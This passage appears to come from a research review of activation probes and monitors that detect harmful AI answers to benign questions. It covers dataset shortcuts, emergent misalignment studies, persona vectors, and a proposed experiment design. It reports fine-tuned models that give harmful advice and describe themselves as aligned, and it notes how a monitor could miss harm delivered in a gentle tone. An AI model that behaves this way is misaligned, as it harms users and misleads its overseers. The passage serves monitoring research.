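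Some of that score could come from the prompt. By these counts, a detector that ranked exchanges only by how often their category is unsafe would have an AUROC of 0.57. Toxic prompts within a category could raise the score further. Sun and colleagues found that two toxicity detectors did better when given the user's message as well as the reply, and attributed this to toxic messages in some of the unsafe exchanges.

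The medical label also fits the parent's question poorly, because Sun and colleagues count medical advice from a general chatbot as unsafe whether or not it is correct. Under that rule, answers giving the right dose and the adult dose are both unsafe, while a suggestion to see a doctor is safe. A detector can therefore do well in this category by recognising medical advice, even if it can't tell good advice from bad.

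A text classifier can do much better on DiaSafety than AERIC did. Sun and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on examples from the dataset, which AERIC had not trained on. RoBERTa caught 86% of the unsafe replies in the test set and wrongly flagged 14% of the safe ones, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.86 for a yes-or-no score. The text therefore contained a strong signal, although some of it may be specific to DiaSafety.

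### Harmful advice to people who asked for help

The other dataset comes closer to the parent's case. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues created it at the UK AI Security Institute to train a safety filter, and describe it in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025). They had GPT-4 write questions about medicine, mental health, careers and relationships, with answers at five levels of harm from 0 to 4. Professionals in each field then graded the answers. The questions were meant to be genuine requests from adults, with no jailbreaks, so nearly all of them are benign. A strict judge might still object to a few on topics such as intent to harm others.

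The 550 test answers in this dataset include 110 at each level, and the published scores imply that AERIC's developers counted levels 1 to 4 as harmful. By that count, 80% of the answers are harmful, although *AERIC* calls the dataset balanced. AERIC's AUPRC of 0.94–0.96 is less impressive than it looks, because random scoring would get about 0.80. A quarter of the harmful answers are at level 1, which Luettgau and colleagues treated as not harmful in their yes-or-no filter. The grades are also noisy, with a Cohen's kappa between graders of 0.35 for medical answers and only 0.11 for mental health.

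Even so, the AUROC of 0.83–0.86 is the best available evidence that a monitor using activations can detect harmful answers to benign prompts. The dataset has few or no malicious requests, so recognising them would help a monitor very little.

The monitor could still use two shortcuts. GPT-4 wrote each question and answer together for a given level of harm, so the questions may differ between levels. Testing a classifier on the questions alone would show how much this matters, but the developers did not report such a test. The answers may also differ in tone. A model told to write harmful advice may sound blunt or overconfident, while safe advice tends to include caveats. The support score, which is trained to be higher on careful and supportive text, raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.84, far more than the paired score did. If the monitor relies mostly on tone, it could miss an adult dose recommended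 in a gentle, careful answer.

Language models that read the text also did well at detecting the clearer cases of harm. Luettgau and colleagues left out the level 2 answers and tested whether models could separate levels 0 and 1 from levels 3 and 4. Llama-3.1-8B was 96% accurate after training on the dataset, and GPT-4o was 93% accurate without that training. AERIC was tested on the harder task of separating level 0 from all the other levels, so its scores are not comparable with these.

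Luettgau and colleagues then used the filter in a trial where 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o, most of them about their health, career or relationships. A manual review of the flagged messages found potentially harmful advice in 0.09% of all the model's messages. Without the filter, 22 people would have received at least one such message. The true rate could be higher, since the review covered only flagged messages. About three quarters of those who discussed a personal issue later said they had followed the model's advice.

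At that rate, about one in every 125 flags from a detector with 45% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would be correct. The detector might still be useful for choosing which messages a stronger model should check, but it could not block answers by itself.

### Models that answer ordinary questions harmfully

Another source of harmful answers to benign prompts is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics.

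Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B separately on six datasets, including insecure code and bad medical advice. They asked each model 350 questions on stereotypes, dangerous advice and sensitive social topics. When asked each question ten times, the models gave at least one harmful answer to 65–97% of the questions, depending on the model. The share was lower with one answer per question, so each model must have answered some questions harmfully on one run and safely on another. A probe that detected only that the model had changed would flag the safe answers too.

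To test whether activations distinguish individual answers, Weckauff and colleagues averaged the activations over each answer and trained linear probes to separate answers scoring 3 or more on a five-point harm scale from the rest. The AUROC was 0.75–0.95, depending on the model and layer. Each of these tests used answers from a single model, so the probes could not succeed merely by detecting that a model had been fine-tuned. Probes trained on one model also did better than chance on every other model.

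This is promising, but the experiment had no prompt-only control, so the probes may have learned which questions tend to get harmful answers. The questions also were not labeled for harm, so some may not be benign.

A probe may be more reliable than asking these models about themselves. The models fine-tuned on insecure code, security advice and legal advice answered in every run that they resembled an aligned AI system, even though they gave harmful answers to other prompts. In all six models, the direction that separated harmful from harmless answers was nearly perpendicular to the one that separated the models' good and bad descriptions of themselves.

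*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) controls for the prompt by using 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts. At each layer, it computes the average difference:

v = (1/50) Σ_i (h_i,misaligned − h_i,aligned)

Here each h is the average activation over one answer. The prompt's shared effect on the two answers cancels out, as in AERIC's paired score. According to the paper, v may also encode differences in content or style. The paper uses v to trace which parts of the model produce the behaviour, not to detect harmful answers.

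### Changed models and individual answers

Other work on activations is mostly about changes in the model. Weckauff and colleagues describe an OpenAI study that found features in activation space that represent a "misaligned persona" and help cause emergent misalignment. This explains why a fine-tuned model misbehaves, but does not by itself give a detection rate for harmful answers among all the model's answers.

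Persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines one as the difference between the mean activations of responses with and without the trait. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* focuses on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and proposes monitoring how a model's personality shifts while people use it. The vectors can also help screen training data. According to VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic*, a measure called projection difference, which scores a whole dataset rather than one answer, predicts how strongly the dataset will push a model towards a trait.

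A persona vector can score a single answer by its dot product with the answer's average activation. But to be used as a harm monitor, it would need testing on individual harmful and safe answers to the same benign questions. A vector for evil might not detect an answer that recommends the adult dose by mistake, because the error involves no harmful intent. The hallucination vector seems a better candidate.

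### From malicious prompts to harmful answers

A limited literature search found no study that trains a probe on malicious prompts and tests it on harmful answers to benign prompts. It also found no probe study that reports results for all four combinations of malicious or benign prompts with harmful or harmless responses.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) comes close to testing harmful answers to benign prompts. It runs probes for particular kinds of harm over both prompts and the model's responses, and displays each token's score as a heat map. The scores change between prompt and response, but the heat maps are examples with harmful prompts and come with no detection rate for harmful answers.

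McKenzie and colleagues' probe responds to innocent questions, but it detects high stakes rather than harm. An exchange is high-stakes if the model's output could have serious consequences, as medical advice can. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe caught 43% of these exchanges, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Even a perfect version of the probe would flag the parent's question whichever dose the model gave. The probe could select exchanges for a closer check, but another detector would have to find the overdose.

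### The missing experiment

A direct test would use one open model and one layer, and vary only the labels and the tokens that each probe reads.

| Probe | Training labels | Training tokens | Test tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt probe | prompt harm | prompt | prompt |
| Transferred prompt probe | prompt harm | prompt | answer |
| Forecasting probe | response harm | prompt | prompt |
| Ordinary response probe | response harm, usual mix of exchanges | answer | answer |
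| Paired response probe | response harm, two answers per prompt | answer | answer |

The transferred prompt probe would show whether what a probe learns from malicious requests also helps it detect harmful answers. Comparing the two response probes would show how much the training mix matters. The researchers should also train text classifiers on the same labels, one given only the prompt and one given the whole exchange, to check whether the activations add anything.

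Every test prompt, benign or harmful, needs both a safe and a harmful answer. A model with emergent misalignment could write them all, since it gives both kinds of answer to some questions. Using one model for all four combinations of prompt and answer would prevent a probe from relying on differences in style between models. The researchers could then run the text through the original model and train every probe on that model's activations.

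Combining existing datasets would be easier, such as using Harmful Advice for the benign prompts and the exchanges from Mishra and colleagues for the malicious ones. But a probe could then learn to recognise the dataset instead of the harm, as Fomin's classifier did.

Graders should label the prompts without seeing the answers. They should then read each answer with its prompt and judge the answer by its likely consequences rather than the user's intent. Grading medical answers would require clinicians or a reliable reference for doses.

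Both answers to a prompt must go into the same set, either training or test. The researchers should also leave whole topics out of training. If a probe trained on answers about careers and relationships also caught answers that recommend dangerous doses, it would have learned something broader than the vocabulary of bad advice on those two topics.

For a fair comparison, each probe's threshold should be set so that the probe flags 1% of the safe answers to benign prompts in a separate validation set. The test would then measure the share of each group flagged at that threshold. If a probe flagged 20 of 2,000 safe answers to benign prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate would be about 0.7–1.5%. With 400 harmful answers to benign prompts, a recall of 50% would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

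The pattern of flags would indicate what each probe had learned.

| What the probe detects | Harmful prompt, harmful answer | Benign prompt, harmful answer | Harmful prompt, safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompts | most | about 1% | most |
| Compliance with malicious requests | most | about 1% | few |
| Harmful answers | most | most | few |

Each benign prompt is paired with a safe answer and a harmful one. A probe that relies only on the prompt or its topic gives both answers the same score, so if it flags 1% of the safe answers, it also flags 1% of the harmful ones. If the transferred prompt probe caught only about 1% of the harmful answers, it would do no better than flagging exchanges at random.
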